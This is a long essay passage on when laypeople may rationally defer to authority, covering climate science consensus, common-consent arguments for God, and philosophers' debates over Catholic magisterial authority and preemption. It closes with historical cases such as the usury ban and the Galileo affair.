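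So a layperson has no good reason to doubt that people are causing most of the warming, a claim the five authors did not flatly deny, and she has good reason to think the warming is harmful. Whether a particular policy is worth its cost is a separate question. Watson points out that a climate scientist may be right about the warming and wrong to back a policy that would not reduce it, because judging whether a policy would work depends on other expertise. The same caution applies to the five authors' warnings about the cost of cutting emissions, since only one of them is an economist.

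Anderson's criteria give a usable answer here, but applying them takes more work than she expected. She wanted the evidence to appear in the first few results of a simple web search. Here a reader has to trace a complaint back to the original paper and notice who reviewed what, and when.

In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had violated the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. In February the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the 2009 finding on legal grounds, without relying on the five authors' report. Health and environmental groups sued over the repeal the same month.

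### Whether belief in God is a consensus

The argument from common consent is that God exists because nearly everyone believes it. Kelly traces it to Plato's *Laws* and counts Cicero, Calvin and Grotius among its supporters. Its crude form is invalid, since everyone can be wrong. Kelly examines a more modest version, on which the fact that a large majority of the world's people believe in God is significant evidence that God exists, though other evidence, such as the existence of evil, may outweigh it.

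Kelly argues that the popularity of a belief supports it only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why so many people hold it. For example, if a man thinks the recycling lorry comes tomorrow but sees that all his neighbours have put their bins out today, he should change his mind, because the best explanation of their behaviour is that the collection is today and they know it. But if nine of the ten people who answered 138 had copied from the tenth, the answer's popularity could be explained without assuming it was true.

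Kelly thinks the best objection to the argument from common consent is that believers did not reach their beliefs independently. More than half of the world's people are Christians or Muslims, and most of them learned their religion from their parents. He remarks that nobody thinks the case for Islam would be stronger if birthrates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. Meierding, in *The Consensus Gentium Argument*, defends the argument with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, and expects better worldwide polls to vindicate it. But polls count believers, and we can infer little from that number about how many people reached the belief independently.

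According to Kelly, one of a defender's two replies is that peoples who had little contact with each other also arrived at religion. This is the right kind of evidence, but it supports something vaguer than God. As De Cruz notes, David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that most peoples believed in some invisible, intelligent power but that hardly any two nations agreed about it. Belief in forest spirits is very different from belief in a single creator of the universe, and isolated peoples did not generally converge on a creator.

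The other reply is that religious belief persists. A child may adopt it from her parents, but she can drop it as an adult, and billions of people do not. This resembles the loose check in the table above, where each person who could have noticed an error but stayed adds a little support. How much depends on how freely people can leave and how seriously they reflect. Kelly compares an unreflective believer to a schoolboy who copies an answer early in an exam and hands it in unchanged.

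People may also keep a belief for the sake of the group. De Cruz (2020), in *Believing to belong*, suggests that the doctrine of the Trinity helped to distinguish some early Christians from others, partly because no other group was likely to come up with such a counterintuitive idea. She thinks something similar happens with climate change in the United States, where in 2018 89 per cent of Democrats but only 35 per cent of Republicans said that people cause global warming. She cites the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked people to match the length of a line after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. About a quarter of the participants always went along with the actors, a quarter never did, and the rest sometimes did, though in interviews afterwards they were confident that the majority had been wrong. Scientists want to belong too, which is another reason to look for findings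 from people like Muller, who started out on the other side.

Some unbelievers answer the argument by saying they are better informed than believers. Kelly replies that less informed people can still add evidence. Suppose one person draws ten marbles from an urn, putting each back, and finds seven black, while another draws six in the same way and finds two black. The first has more evidence, but she should still lower her estimate of the share of black marbles from 70 per cent to about 56 per cent, which is 9 out of 16. With enough further estimates from other people, her own would hardly matter. The example works because each draw adds independent evidence, which a child does not do by learning the catechism.

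Kelly does not reach a firm verdict. De Cruz concludes that common consent is weak evidence for God, which seems right. The persistence of religious belief and the religions of isolated peoples give it some weight, but far less than the number of believers suggests.

### Convergence in science, divergence in religion

Taylor Davis treats disagreement between religions as evidence against them. The argument builds on work by Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins, who held that evolution gives us reason to trust our beliefs only when there is a link between a belief's truth and its success. They called this link a "Milvian Bridge", after the battle that the emperor Constantine won in 312 and credited to his new Christian faith. Ancestors with true beliefs about predators survived more often, and scientists test their theories with the same everyday reasoning, but Griffiths and Wilkins found no such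 link for religion.

Davis applies this test to cultures instead of genes. According to Launonen and Visala in *Milvian Bridges in Science, Religion, and Theology*, he argues that scientific beliefs spread because they yield accurate predictions, whereas religious beliefs spread because they make people cooperate, which false beliefs can do as well as true ones. Children in both India and the United States learn that the Earth goes round the sun, but belief in karma is common in India and belief in the Christian God is common in the United States. Christianity became popular in the Philippines only after Spain colonised the islands. Davis allows that a few philosophers and theologians may have good reasons for their faith, but he thinks most believers inherit theirs.

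Launonen and Visala, two Finnish scholars who defend Christian belief, object that Davis compares the experts of one field with the laypeople of another. School science comes from experts, so it should be compared with the teaching of theologians. Experts in history, sociology and ethics also disagree widely, yet few people conclude that their methods have nothing to do with truth. Historians also do not mainly make predictions. Launonen and Visala place the academic disciplines on a scale, with the natural sciences at the top, history and psychology in the middle, and ethics, philosophy and theology at the bottom.

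Comparing experts with experts is fairer than Davis's comparison, but Catholic theologians, Shia jurists and Buddhist scholars have all studied for decades and still disagree about whether there is a God and what he has revealed. Launonen and Visala put theology at the low end of their scale, which in effect gives up the strong version of the equal-footing claim for climate science but keeps the middle version for theology and philosophy.

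Launonen and Visala also argue that theologians do converge to some extent, since thinkers in Greece and India developed similar arguments from the order of nature to a designer, apparently without learning them from one another. This is their best evidence, because common consent otherwise lacks such independence. But the thinkers may have shared a bias. De Cruz cites an experiment in which professional biologists, when they had to answer quickly, endorsed statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". If people readily see purpose where there is none, thinkers in many cultures would arrive at design arguments even without a designer. If the chance of this were even 50 per cent, their agreement could at most double the odds that a designer exists. Kojonen, who shares many of Launonen and Visala's conclusions, grants that common human biases can produce convergence.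 Indian philosophers did not all agree, either, since Buddhists rejected a creator.

For specifically Christian belief, Launonen and Visala turn to the resurrection, citing Gary Habermas, who reviewed more than 1,400 scholarly publications and reported that about 75 per cent favoured arguments that the tomb of Jesus was empty. This looks like Cook's method applied to the New Testament, but many people become experts on the New Testament because they are already Christians. Such selection can be strong in philosophy too. In a 2009 survey, about 72 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, against about 15 per cent of philosophers overall.

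Launonen and Visala also mention scholars whose conclusions went against their own side, which is the more telling evidence. The Jewish New Testament scholar Pinchas Lapide is usually read as accepting that the resurrection happened, though he remained a Jew. But Launonen and Visala concede that people also convert away from Christianity, and that a strong argument would have to show that evidence plays a larger part in conversions to it than from it. Nobody has shown this. Comparable evidence is easier to find in climate science, where Muller changed his mind because of his own measurements.

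Kojonen adds objections to Davis's account of why religions spread. Scholars still dispute whether belief in watchful gods made large societies possible. Even if it did, that would not explain why the Bible and the Quran have the contents they do. Kojonen finds it plausible that religions have an advantage if they value truth and can argue for their teachings. He also points out that people know about religious diversity only through testimony. If only beliefs that separate cultures reached independently deserved trust, nobody could trust the reports on which Davis's argument depends.

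These objections show that Davis has not proved that truth played no part in the spread of religions. But a believer still needs some evidence that it did, and the history of how a religion spread does not provide it. Launonen and Visala agree with Kojonen that a true revelation would spread by contact, which answers Davis's complaint about the Philippines. But a false religion would also spread by contact, so the pattern is about equally likely either way and supports neither side.

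Launonen and Visala's last reply concerns ordinary believers. American students in one study gave "bad blood" as a cause of diabetes, which they had not learned from their professors. Launonen and Visala argue that folk beliefs, scientific or religious, are justified to the extent that experts keep them in check. Most pastors have studied theology for years, so a churchgoer who listens to hers can be justified in believing a doctrine she could not defend herself. This reasonably extends Hardwig's account of laypeople to churches, but her grounds can be no better than those of her pastor's teachers.

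## Deferring to the Catholic Church against one's own judgement

The Catholic Church holds that its highest teachers have more than years of study behind them, because God always helps them and sometimes keeps them from error altogether. It asks members to accept their teaching even when a member's own reasoning leads to a different conclusion. Several philosophers have argued that deferring in this way can be as reasonable as following a doctor's advice against one's own hunch.

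### What the Church asks its members to accept

Catholics call the teaching authority of the pope, and of the bishops in union with him, the magisterium. The Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964) sets out when this authority is infallible, meaning that it cannot err. The bishops teach infallibly when they define a doctrine with the pope in a general council, or when, though scattered across the world, they agree with him that a position on faith or morals is definitive. The pope can also define a doctrine infallibly by himself, as supreme teacher of the Church. His definitions need nobody's approval, "nor do they allow an appeal to any other judgment."

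The council's reason is that the Holy Spirit assists the pope and bishops. They claim to preserve and explain what God revealed to the apostles, not to receive new revelations. The council expected them to study that revelation by suitable means as well as rely on divine help.

The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction to theologians from the Vatican's office for doctrine, explains how firmly members must accept different teachings. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, who later became Pope Benedict XVI, signed it as head of the office. It asks for three grades of assent:

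1. The Church infallibly declares some teachings to be part of God's revelation, such as the divinity of Christ. Members owe these the assent of faith, which means believing them on God's own word.
2. It teaches others definitively because they are closely connected with revelation. Members must firmly accept and hold them. In 1998 the Congregation gave as an example the teaching that only men can be priests.
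3. It teaches many more without claiming to settle the matter, for instance in most of what popes write in their letters to the whole Church. Members owe these a "religious submission of will and intellect", and outward compliance is not enough.

The third grade covers teachings that the Church asks members to believe but does not call infallible. The Congregation admits that some past statements on practical questions had deficiencies, because bishops and their advisers had not considered every side of the matter. But it denies that the magisterium is habitually mistaken, and says that God assists even its non-infallible decisions. A theologian is therefore not justified in disagreeing just because he thinks the opposite view more probable, or because his conscience tells him to. He should study the question further and take his objections to the Church authorities, not to the press. If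 he still cannot agree, he must stay open to the teaching, and may have "to suffer for the truth, in silence and prayer".

The Congregation also says that God's help gives a teaching "a validity beyond its argumentation", so a Catholic can think the bishops argued badly for a conclusion and still believe it is true. Climate scientists could not ask for the same trust, because if every argument for human-caused warming failed, their agreement would be no reason to believe in it. The Congregation also rejects appeals to a consensus of theologians against the magisterium, whereas a layperson's best evidence about the climate is the consensus of specialists.

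### Zagzebski's argument from self-trust

Linda Zagzebski, a Catholic philosopher at the University of Oklahoma, defended belief on authority in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She addressed readers who think that a rational person should rely on herself, and argued in four steps that self-reliance, applied consistently, leads to belief on authority. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarises the book and answers objections.

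Zagzebski begins with trust in oneself. People can't show that their eyes, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so any proof would be circular. They trust these faculties anyway, and she thinks this is rational, because doubting them would conflict with nearly everything they do, and rational people try to resolve conflicts among their beliefs, feelings and actions.

Next she extends this trust to other people. They have the same kinds of faculties and the same desire for truth, and it is inconsistent to treat like cases differently. So another person's belief always gives one some reason to share it, though often a weak one.

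The third step concerns people who are more likely than oneself to be right. Here Zagzebski borrows from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that a legitimate government's directive replaces a citizen's own reasons about what to do. She holds that an authority's belief in a proposition p likewise "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p and is not simply added". This replacement, called preemption, is reasonable when one has carefully judged that one is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out oneself.

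She applies the same reasoning to communities, including churches, but with a different test. A religious community has authority for members who judge that the beliefs and actions they take from its teachings and directives will survive their own careful reflection better than those they would work out independently.

In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, Anne Baril questions whether a reason to trust oneself is also a reason to trust others. Suppose someone offers you a cupcake for trusting yourself. Even if Joe's faculties are just like yours, the offer gives you no reason to trust him unless you get a cupcake for that too. Similarly, if the reason for trusting oneself is inner harmony, it is a reason to trust others only if trusting them also brings harmony. In *Epistemic Authority and Conscientious Belief*, Charity Anderson (2014; not the Anderson who proposed the tests for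 climate experts) adds that people are similarly able to tell the time or see that it is raining, but their abilities differ greatly on harder subjects.

These objections weaken the second step but do little harm to the conclusion. Most people have a better reason than harmony for trusting others, since they have often checked what others told them and found it true. Zagzebski also replies that she meant the principle to be weak. She wants people to treat others' beliefs as innocent until proven guilty, and justifying anything as strong as obedience requires the third step.

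### Preemption in numbers

Suppose that a patient and her doctor each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about her health. The doctor is right 90 per cent of the time and the patient 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. On average, the results are:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient right | 63 | 7 |
| Patient wrong | 27 | 3 |

A patient and her doctor disagree on 34 questions, and the doctor is right on 27 of them, about 79 per cent. If the patient always follows the doctor, she gets 90 answers right. If she follows her own judgement in half of the disagreements, with no special insight into which half, she gets 80. Raz used this argument about a financial adviser, and Zagzebski applied it to belief. The argument is strong because the patient will do worse by acting on her own view, even if she feels sure of it each time.

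Her own view is still useful evidence, because when she and the doctor agree, they are right 63 times out of 66, or about 95 per cent of the time. If she ignored it, she would be 90 per cent confident in the doctor's answer every time, which is too little when they agree and too much when they disagree. Preemption is therefore a good way for her to choose an answer, but not to decide how confident to be in it.

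Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks that this defence of it fails. Raz's investor must either sell his shares or keep them, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the patient suspended judgement in all 34 disagreements, she would miss 27 true beliefs and avoid 7 false ones. That is better than deferring if she thinks a false belief is more than 27/7 (nearly four) times as bad as a true one is good.

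Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that one should suspend judgement when the expert does. But the doctor in the example reached her answer without taking the patient's view into account, and their disagreement lowers the chance that she is right from 90 to 79 per cent. Zagzebski also accepts that a person who hates error more than she loves truth may reasonably withhold belief more often, which grants much of Keren's point.

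Keren also objects that someone is not an authority for us merely because she is more likely than we are to be right. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and Al would pick the right one 10 per cent of the time and Sue 15 per cent. Al does better by following Sue, but it would be silly of him to believe what she says. Zagzebski noticed this problem in her book. Keren's solution is that, to defer to an authority, one must have grounds to think that she has good reasons of her own for her belief. A government can create a reason to drive on the left by passing a law, but an expert can only pass on reasons for belief that already exist.

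The Church can create a duty to fast on Good Friday by deciding that Catholics must, but it cannot make a doctrine true by teaching it. Its word is therefore a good reason to believe a doctrine only if the pope and bishops have some way of knowing whether it is true. Hardwig required the same of every chain of testimony. The Church answers that the apostles witnessed the revelation and that the Holy Spirit helps their successors to interpret it.

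### How anyone could know the 90 per cent

A church, like a jurist, is harder to check than a doctor, because nobody can count how many of its doctrines about the Trinity or purgatory turned out to be right. In *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority*, Lara Buchak accepts that religious authorities have no objective track record, because people disagree about the answers in metaphysics and morals.

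In principle, a person could estimate the Church's reliability from how often it agrees with her. If she is right 70 per cent of the time and it is right a fraction *a* of the time, independently, they will agree on a fraction

0.7 × *a* + 0.3 × (1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.4 × *a*

of yes-or-no questions. That is 66 per cent if the Church is right 90 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent if it does no better than a coin. A few hundred moral questions would be enough to tell these apart. But she would need to know that she herself was right 70 per cent of the time on such questions, and she would need to have formed her views without the Church's help. Someone raised as a Catholic will agree with the Church often whether it is right or wrong, because she learned from it.

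Buchak suggests other grounds for deference. A reader may conclude that the Bible taught moral truths unknown elsewhere when it was written, or that she usually turned out to be wrong when she disagreed with it in the past. Her parents and teachers, whom she has found reliable on other matters, may also defer to the Church. Buchak concedes that a believer's standards will come partly from the tradition she is judging, but argues that meeting them is still an achievement because the tradition could fail to do so. This is true, since a church that contradicted itself or made false predictions would lose some credibility even by its own standards. But other religions can meet their own standards too, so this does little to favour any one of them.

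Suppose that someone undecided about Catholicism thinks the Church would be right on 90 per cent of disputed questions if God guided it, and on 50 per cent if he did not. Let *g* be the probability that God guides it. She should then expect it to be right with probability 0.5 + 0.4*g*, the same formula that applied to a scripture's uncheckable claims. If her own judgement is right on 70 per cent of these questions, she should expect the Church to be more reliable than she is only if *g* is above 0.5. The argument for preemption therefore gives her a reason to submit only if she already thinks God probably guides the Church.

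She might more humbly suppose that she is right on such questions no more often than a coin toss. The Church would then be the better guide even if *g* were only 10 per cent. But at that value it would be right just 54 per cent of the time, and she would be in Al's position with Sue.

John Locke made a similar point in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in the late seventeenth century. He defined faith as assent to a proposition "upon the credit of the proposer, as coming from God", and held that whatever God reveals is certainly true but that reason must judge whether God has revealed it. Matthew Benton, in *Believing on Authority*, raises the same difficulty for Zagzebski, who holds that believing a speaker means accepting the speaker's invitation to trust. Someone who thinks she has a message from God must first decide who is speaking, because the message may come from her own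 wishes. She needs evidence to decide this, including evidence about how trustworthy her tradition is.

Zagzebski commends Benton's discussion and treats his question as one that arises before trust begins. She tells another critic, John Cottingham, that she avoided appealing to divine providence because of her audience. She relied instead on our ability to recognise the wisest people, such as Jesus, Socrates and the Buddha, and on the traditions that preserve their insights. Her argument therefore leaves out the reason the Church gives for its own authority. It also faces Clifford's problem of rival prophets, because Jesus and the Buddha disagreed about God.

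### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Trent Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, defends Locke's view that faith is belief based on the evidence of an expert's word. Dougherty is a Catholic who vowed obedience to the Church when he was confirmed as an adult, and he thinks that Catholics do not need preemption. He argues that expertise comes in degrees, and compares two people's knowledge of a subject to two dials that can each be at any setting. A rule that tells people to use their own reasoning until the gap is large enough, and then to set it aside, ignores these differences of degree.

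His alternative works like a student's final grade. Maria is 80 per cent confident of something, and Dougherty, looking at the same evidence, is 90 per cent confident. If he thinks that her opinion should count twice as much as his, he should end up at

(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.83.

If her opinion should count only a tenth more than his, the result is about 0.85. Averaging suits this case because both are judging the same evidence. When two people have independent evidence, as the doctor and patient do, their agreement should make them more confident than either was alone. But both methods use every opinion and give more weight to the better judge's.

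Dougherty allows two exceptions. A person who became certain that she had no idea what she was doing should give her own reasoning no weight, though he doubts that anyone should ever be that certain. A person may also decide not to think a question through because an expert's answer will be so much better that the effort would be wasted. He suspects that this common and sensible decision makes preemption look plausible. But it is a decision about how to spend one's time, made before the person has any reasons of her own to set aside.

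Zagzebski answers that Dougherty ignores Raz's argument that people do better if they let an authority replace their own judgement. That argument holds for choosing between two answers, but Dougherty's method usually gives the same answers as deferring to the authority. If the patient weighs the doctor's opinion correctly, she will follow it in all 34 disagreements, and will also know to be less confident in those cases. She would depart from it only when she had unusually good evidence of her own, and then she should.

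Zagzebski also thinks it is wrong to describe religious loyalty as a kind of weighing. She says that a believer invests herself in her church and does not tell herself that she is 70 per cent sure of it and 68 per cent sure of another. But a person can commit herself fully without being fully confident. For example, people commit themselves to one spouse without being certain that the marriage will last.

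Preemption seems least plausible when the authority and the follower already agree. Christoph Jäger points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that the follower would then have to replace her own good reasons with the bare fact that the authority shares her belief. A student who has proved a theorem does not forget the proof when her teacher confirms it. Jäger prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps people weigh each of their own reasons and so understand the subject better. In Benton's simpler example, I know that Jack went up the hill, and you tell me that Jack and Jill did. I can take your word for both without losing what I knew about Jack.

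The Congregation would agree with Jäger up to a point, since it describes theology as the search for the reasons behind the faith. But it gives understanding a subordinate role. A theologian may find new reasons for a teaching, but if he finds reasons against it, he has a duty to study further and remain open to changing his mind.

Some of these disputes are about what people owe an authority. In *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, Benjamin McMyler (2014) argues that a person who copies her neighbour's gardening methods is not under the neighbour's authority, because the neighbour has not told her to do anything. Zagzebski replies that whoever knows best knew it before saying so, so even a navigation system can be an authority in her sense. She agrees, though, that telling adds a relationship of trust. The Church claims more than this, because it says that its members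 have a duty to believe it. Keren thinks that experts too can create a duty to believe. Dougherty denies that the Church's authority over belief differs in kind from an expert's. He compares God to an expert on horses, whom people should believe because he knows about horses, not because he has power over them.

### Predatory experts

Zagzebski holds that an authority's word gives the same reason for belief whatever its content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, one would have had reason to believe that instead. Jennifer Lackey, who prefers experts to act as advisers, argued in 2021 that this leaves people open to exploitation by a "predatory expert". Suppose a spiritual director, whose advice on prayer has always been good, tells a follower that God wants her to hand over her savings and keep it secret. Her own doubts are her best warning, but under Zagzebski's principle of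 preemption, his word should replace them.

Buchak replies that the follower keeps track of the strength of the evidence even while she defers, and can stop treating the director as an authority if the evidence against him becomes strong. This reduces the danger, but it means that her own reasons still count while she defers, as Dougherty thinks they should, and she may lose her savings before those reasons are strong enough to make her stop. Dropping the rule that content does not matter would help more. The director has a good record on prayer but none on money that would come to him, and Hardwig already held that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer.

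### Rejecting a single teaching

The philosopher Tony Coady, writing about the Church as an institution, objected that Zagzebski's theory seems to require accepting an authority completely or not at all. Zagzebski denies this. A Catholic may reflect carefully on a teaching and conclude that the Church is no more likely than she is to be right about it. If she did this very often, it would weaken her belief that the Church is generally more reliable than she is. But members can disagree about some doctrines, and even about which ones they must share to remain members.

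This is much more permissive than the Congregation, which does not let a theologian justify disagreement by his opinion that the opposite view is more probable. That rule may mean that he should not reject a teaching just because his own arguments point the other way. This is good advice if the magisterium is more reliable than he is, and a doctor would tell a patient the same. Or it may mean that he should accept the teaching even if he still thinks it improbable after allowing for the magisterium's reliability. The argument for preemption does not support this second reading. If the Church is right 90 per cent of the time, but he has evidence on one question that makes him right 95 per cent of the time, then when they disagree on that question the odds are 0.1 × 0.95 to 0.9 × 0.05, or about 2 to 1, in his favour.

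People often overestimate how good their evidence is, so a theologian should be slow to think that his is good enough to go against the Church. Zagzebski advises people who disagree to go with whatever they trust most when thinking as carefully as they can. Charity Anderson objects that this lets people stick to their strongest beliefs, since those have already survived the most reflection. She also doubts that people know when they are being careful, because those who fail like to think they did their best. And to judge whether a belief will survive future reflection, people would have to predict evidence they have not yet seen.

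Zagzebski answers that every belief is a bet that future evidence will not overturn it, and that people constantly make such bets. She adds that people partly decide who their future selves will be, and that each person has to choose which beliefs to treat as part of herself. Many people do hold their religion this way. But then a belief's survival is a poor sign of its truth, because a belief that someone has decided to keep will probably survive whether or not it is true. A patient's belief that her medicine works faces a harder test, since she may stay ill however much she identifies with that belief.

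Coady also worries that the people with power in an institution may not be its wisest. Zagzebski agrees that when those in power lead a community's reflection, it is strongly biased towards keeping them in power, and says that a community must listen to outside critics and to its own dissenters. The Congregation condemns public dissent by theologians and says that the Church may withdraw their permission to teach. This rule protects members from theologians' mistakes but makes it harder for them to learn of the bishops' mistakes. Later changes in Catholic teaching may point to some of these.

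### Faith as a risky commitment

Buchak offers a different defence, which lets believers keep a belief that their present evidence alone would not justify. On her account, having faith in a claim means committing to take risks on it without looking for further evidence, and keeping that commitment if contrary evidence appears. A person who has faith in a friend confides in her without first asking others whether she can keep a secret, and continues to confide in her after somebody calls her a gossip. Buchak also counts belief itself as a risk, because a person who cares about truth is worse off if the belief is false.

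Such a commitment is rational, she argues, if three conditions hold:

1. The person already has good evidence for the claim.
2. Contrary evidence, if it appeared, would not be conclusive.
3. The commitment has benefits that she can get only by following through on it, or would be costly to abandon.

To illustrate the third condition, suppose a patient thinks a long treatment is 60 per cent likely to be right for her. Finishing it is worth 10 points if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, and stopping early is worth 0. Halfway through, she can do some research, which points the right way 70 per cent of the time. If she finishes the treatment regardless of what she finds, she can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If she stops when the research is unfavourable, she has a 42 per cent chance of finishing a right treatment and a 12 per cent chance of finishing a wrong one, so she can expect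 4.2 − 1.2 = 3 points.

So keeping an open mind is better by one point. But suppose that committing herself at the start brings 2 extra points if the treatment is right, perhaps because she then takes her pills more regularly. Commitment is now worth 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 points, slightly more than keeping an open mind. If the research turns out badly, her confidence will fall to 39 per cent. Carrying on then has an expected loss of about 1.4 points, so it makes sense only if she would lose more than that by breaking off.

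Buchak's examples from the Bible fit this pattern. Moses could not have led his people out of Egypt if he had changed his plans every time Pharaoh changed his mind. Religious life also has the benefits of other long commitments, such as marriage. A Catholic who became a Buddhist would have to start again with new sources and assumptions. These points explain well why a believer may reasonably stay in her church through a year of doubt.

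Buchak also claims that deference to experts is typically a form of faith. A physics student whose answer differs from her professor's assumes that the professor is right, even if she cannot find her own mistake. She may not know enough to notice when she is wrong, and trusting the professor makes her more likely to look for the error and learn from it. An apprentice who abandons his teacher's plan for his own halfway through building a cabinet may ruin it. In each case the novice starts with some evidence of the expert's ability, defers through periods of doubt, and either learns enough to judge for himself or finds out that the expert is a fraud.

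This is a good account of apprentices and students, but it does not show that most trust in experts is faith. By Buchak's own account, faith in an expert is "inert" when people are pessimistic enough about their own reasoning, meaning that they behave just as they would if they treated the expert's word as very strong evidence. The patient in the table is in that position, since the doctor is still 79 per cent likely to be right even after the two disagree. A layperson who accepts that people are warming the planet is in the same position. She has no project that would fail if she changed her mind, and she needs no commitment to keep her belief steady.

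Buchak's argument that deference is a special case of faith also has a gap. She reasons that a person who ignores all further evidence will ignore her own reasoning, because that is one kind of evidence. This shows that a person with faith in an authority will defer to it, but not that a person who defers has faith, because she may ignore her own amateur reasoning and still pay attention to all other evidence. A sensible patient takes her antibiotics even if an article made her doubt them, but she goes back to the doctor if her fever has not dropped after three days and may ask for a second opinion, both of which doctors encourage.

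Buchak also says that a person should give up faith when the evidence against it becomes strong enough, and that this is why people are not stuck with the religion of their childhood. The Church does not accept this limit for its central doctrines. The First Vatican Council declared in 1870 that those who have received the faith from the Church can never have a just reason to change it or call it into question. Buchak's conditions can justify remaining a Catholic through serious doubt, but not the Council's declaration.

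## How two churches handled teachings that changed or failed

Some church teachings, unlike those on purgatory or the Trinity, can be checked against the motion of the planets, the passing of a predicted date, or a later teaching of the same church. If a church once taught that an act is always a sin and now teaches that it is not, at least one of those teachings is wrong, and an outsider can know this without knowing which one. The Catholic Church and the Jehovah's Witnesses have both had teachings that changed or failed, and both explain them in ways that leave their authority intact.

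### Lending at interest

In 1450 the Catholic Church taught that lending money in the hope of any profit on the loan was a mortal sin, which leads to hell unless the sinner repents. "Usury" then meant any sum beyond the amount lent, however small the extra and however rich the borrower. John Noonan, an American legal scholar and later a federal judge who spent decades studying the history of Catholic moral teaching, listed the authorities behind the rule in *Authority, Usury and Contraception* (1966).

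Popes based the usury ban on the words of Jesus in Luke's gospel, "Lend, hoping nothing thereby." Three general councils condemned usury between 1139 and the early fourteenth century, and the last of them, at Vienne, decreed that anyone who stubbornly denied usury was a sin should be punished as a heretic. Pope Alexander III refused to relax the ban even to raise ransom for captives. As far as Noonan could tell from the written record, every bishop and theologian agreed with it. According to the Second Vatican Council, worldwide agreement among bishops can make a teaching infallible. The agreement on usury comes close to that, though a defender of infallibility can deny that the bishops meant to settle the matter for good.

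Many Catholic bankers and depositors did not follow the rule as theologians understood it. Wealthy Florentines deposited money with the Medici bank, which paid them interest "at its discretion", so that nobody had strictly promised a profit. Theologians replied that hoping for a profit was already a sin. In the sixteenth century some theologians began to defend contracts that worked like loans, such as an arrangement in which an investor became a partner in a business and then insured himself against losing his capital. Popes condemned several of these contracts, but theologians went on defending them.

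In 1745 Benedict XIV, in *Vix pervenit*, restated the old rule that interest on a loan is wrong, even if it is moderate, the borrower is rich and the money goes into a profitable business. But he allowed that circumstances outside the loan could entitle the lender to something extra. Theologians had already made generous use of this exception, for instance to compensate a lender who gave up another investment. From 1830 the Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal court, told priests not to trouble people who confessed to earning interest. According to *Usury*, the Jesuit Arthur Vermeersch's 1912 article in the Catholic Encyclopedia, the Vatican had never issued a doctrinal decree on the change but was by then lending its own money at interest.

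Vermeersch thought that only the economy had changed. When there were few profitable investments, a lender gave up little by lending, whereas in a modern economy he always gives up something. This explains part of the change in teaching. But the Florentines of 1450 already had plenty of ways to invest, and theologians still told them that they were sinning. Theologians also changed their minds about risk. Lending had always been risky, but no theologian in 1450 accepted the danger of not being repaid as a reason to charge interest, and some did by the end of the seventeenth century.

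The Vatican's own theological commission does not attribute the change solely to the economy. In a text published by the Holy See (2014), it credits a "new awareness among lay people involved in business" and fresh thinking by theologians about money, and it calls the result a clear development of teaching.

### Galileo and the motion of the Earth

Astronomers have settled whether the Earth moves, so this teaching can be checked against a fact. In 1616 theologians advising the Roman Inquisition judged it heretical to say that the sun stands still at the centre of the world. The cardinals in charge of banning books then declared the Earth's motion false and contrary to Scripture, and suspended Copernicus's book until it was corrected. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine told Galileo to give up the view. In 1632 Galileo published a dialogue in which the defender of Copernicus had by far the stronger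 arguments. The Inquisition tried him the next year and made him renounce the Earth's motion. It kept him under house arrest for the rest of his life, as Astronomy's *The pope addresses the Galileo affair* (2025) recounts.

No pope or council ever defined the Earth's stillness as a doctrine, so the case does not refute the Church's claim to be infallible under certain conditions. It does count against the reliability of teachings that Catholics must accept even though they carry no guarantee of infallibility. The cardinals who issued the decree and the sentence had the approval of two popes, but they had no special means of knowing whether the Earth moves. Clifford's old whaler likewise had no special means of knowing the thickness of the ice at the Pole when he stated it.

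The Church slowly gave up its opposition to the teaching that the Earth moves. In 1758 it dropped its general ban on books that taught this, and in 1822 the Holy Office allowed Catholics to print such books in Rome. Galileo's dialogue came off the list of banned books in 1835. The Second Vatican Council deplored Christians who had failed to respect the independence of science. *A Commentary to the Contemporary Attitude of Church's Magisterium* explains that the council alluded to Galileo by citing a biography of him in a footnote. John Paul II returned to the case in 1979. According to *The Church's Most Recent Attempt to Dispel the Galileo Myth* (2017), a commission began work in 1981, and he closed it with a speech on 31 October 1992.

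In the speech the pope said that the theologians of Galileo's time had wrongly thought that the literal sense of Scripture fixed the structure of the physical world, and he judged Galileo the better interpreter of the Bible. John Paul II, in *The Galileo Affair*, also criticised Galileo for refusing to present the Copernican system as a hypothesis when he had no conclusive proof. The criticism is partly fair. Galileo's favourite argument, from the tides, was wrong, and astronomers first observed a direct effect of the Earth's motion on starlight in the 1720s. But the Inquisition made Galileo swear that he rejected the Earth's motion, not merely say that he was unsure of it.

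Headlines in 1992 reported that the Church had admitted its mistake in condemning Galileo 359 years earlier. Historians were more critical. Massimo Bucciantini, whose verdict appears in *Galileo después de la Comisión Pontificia*, valued the commission's work on the documents but found its interpretations often weak, because it admitted errors everyone already knew or revived old defences. The pope also spoke of an error by "theologians", though cardinals had issued the decree and passed the sentence.

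### Religious liberty

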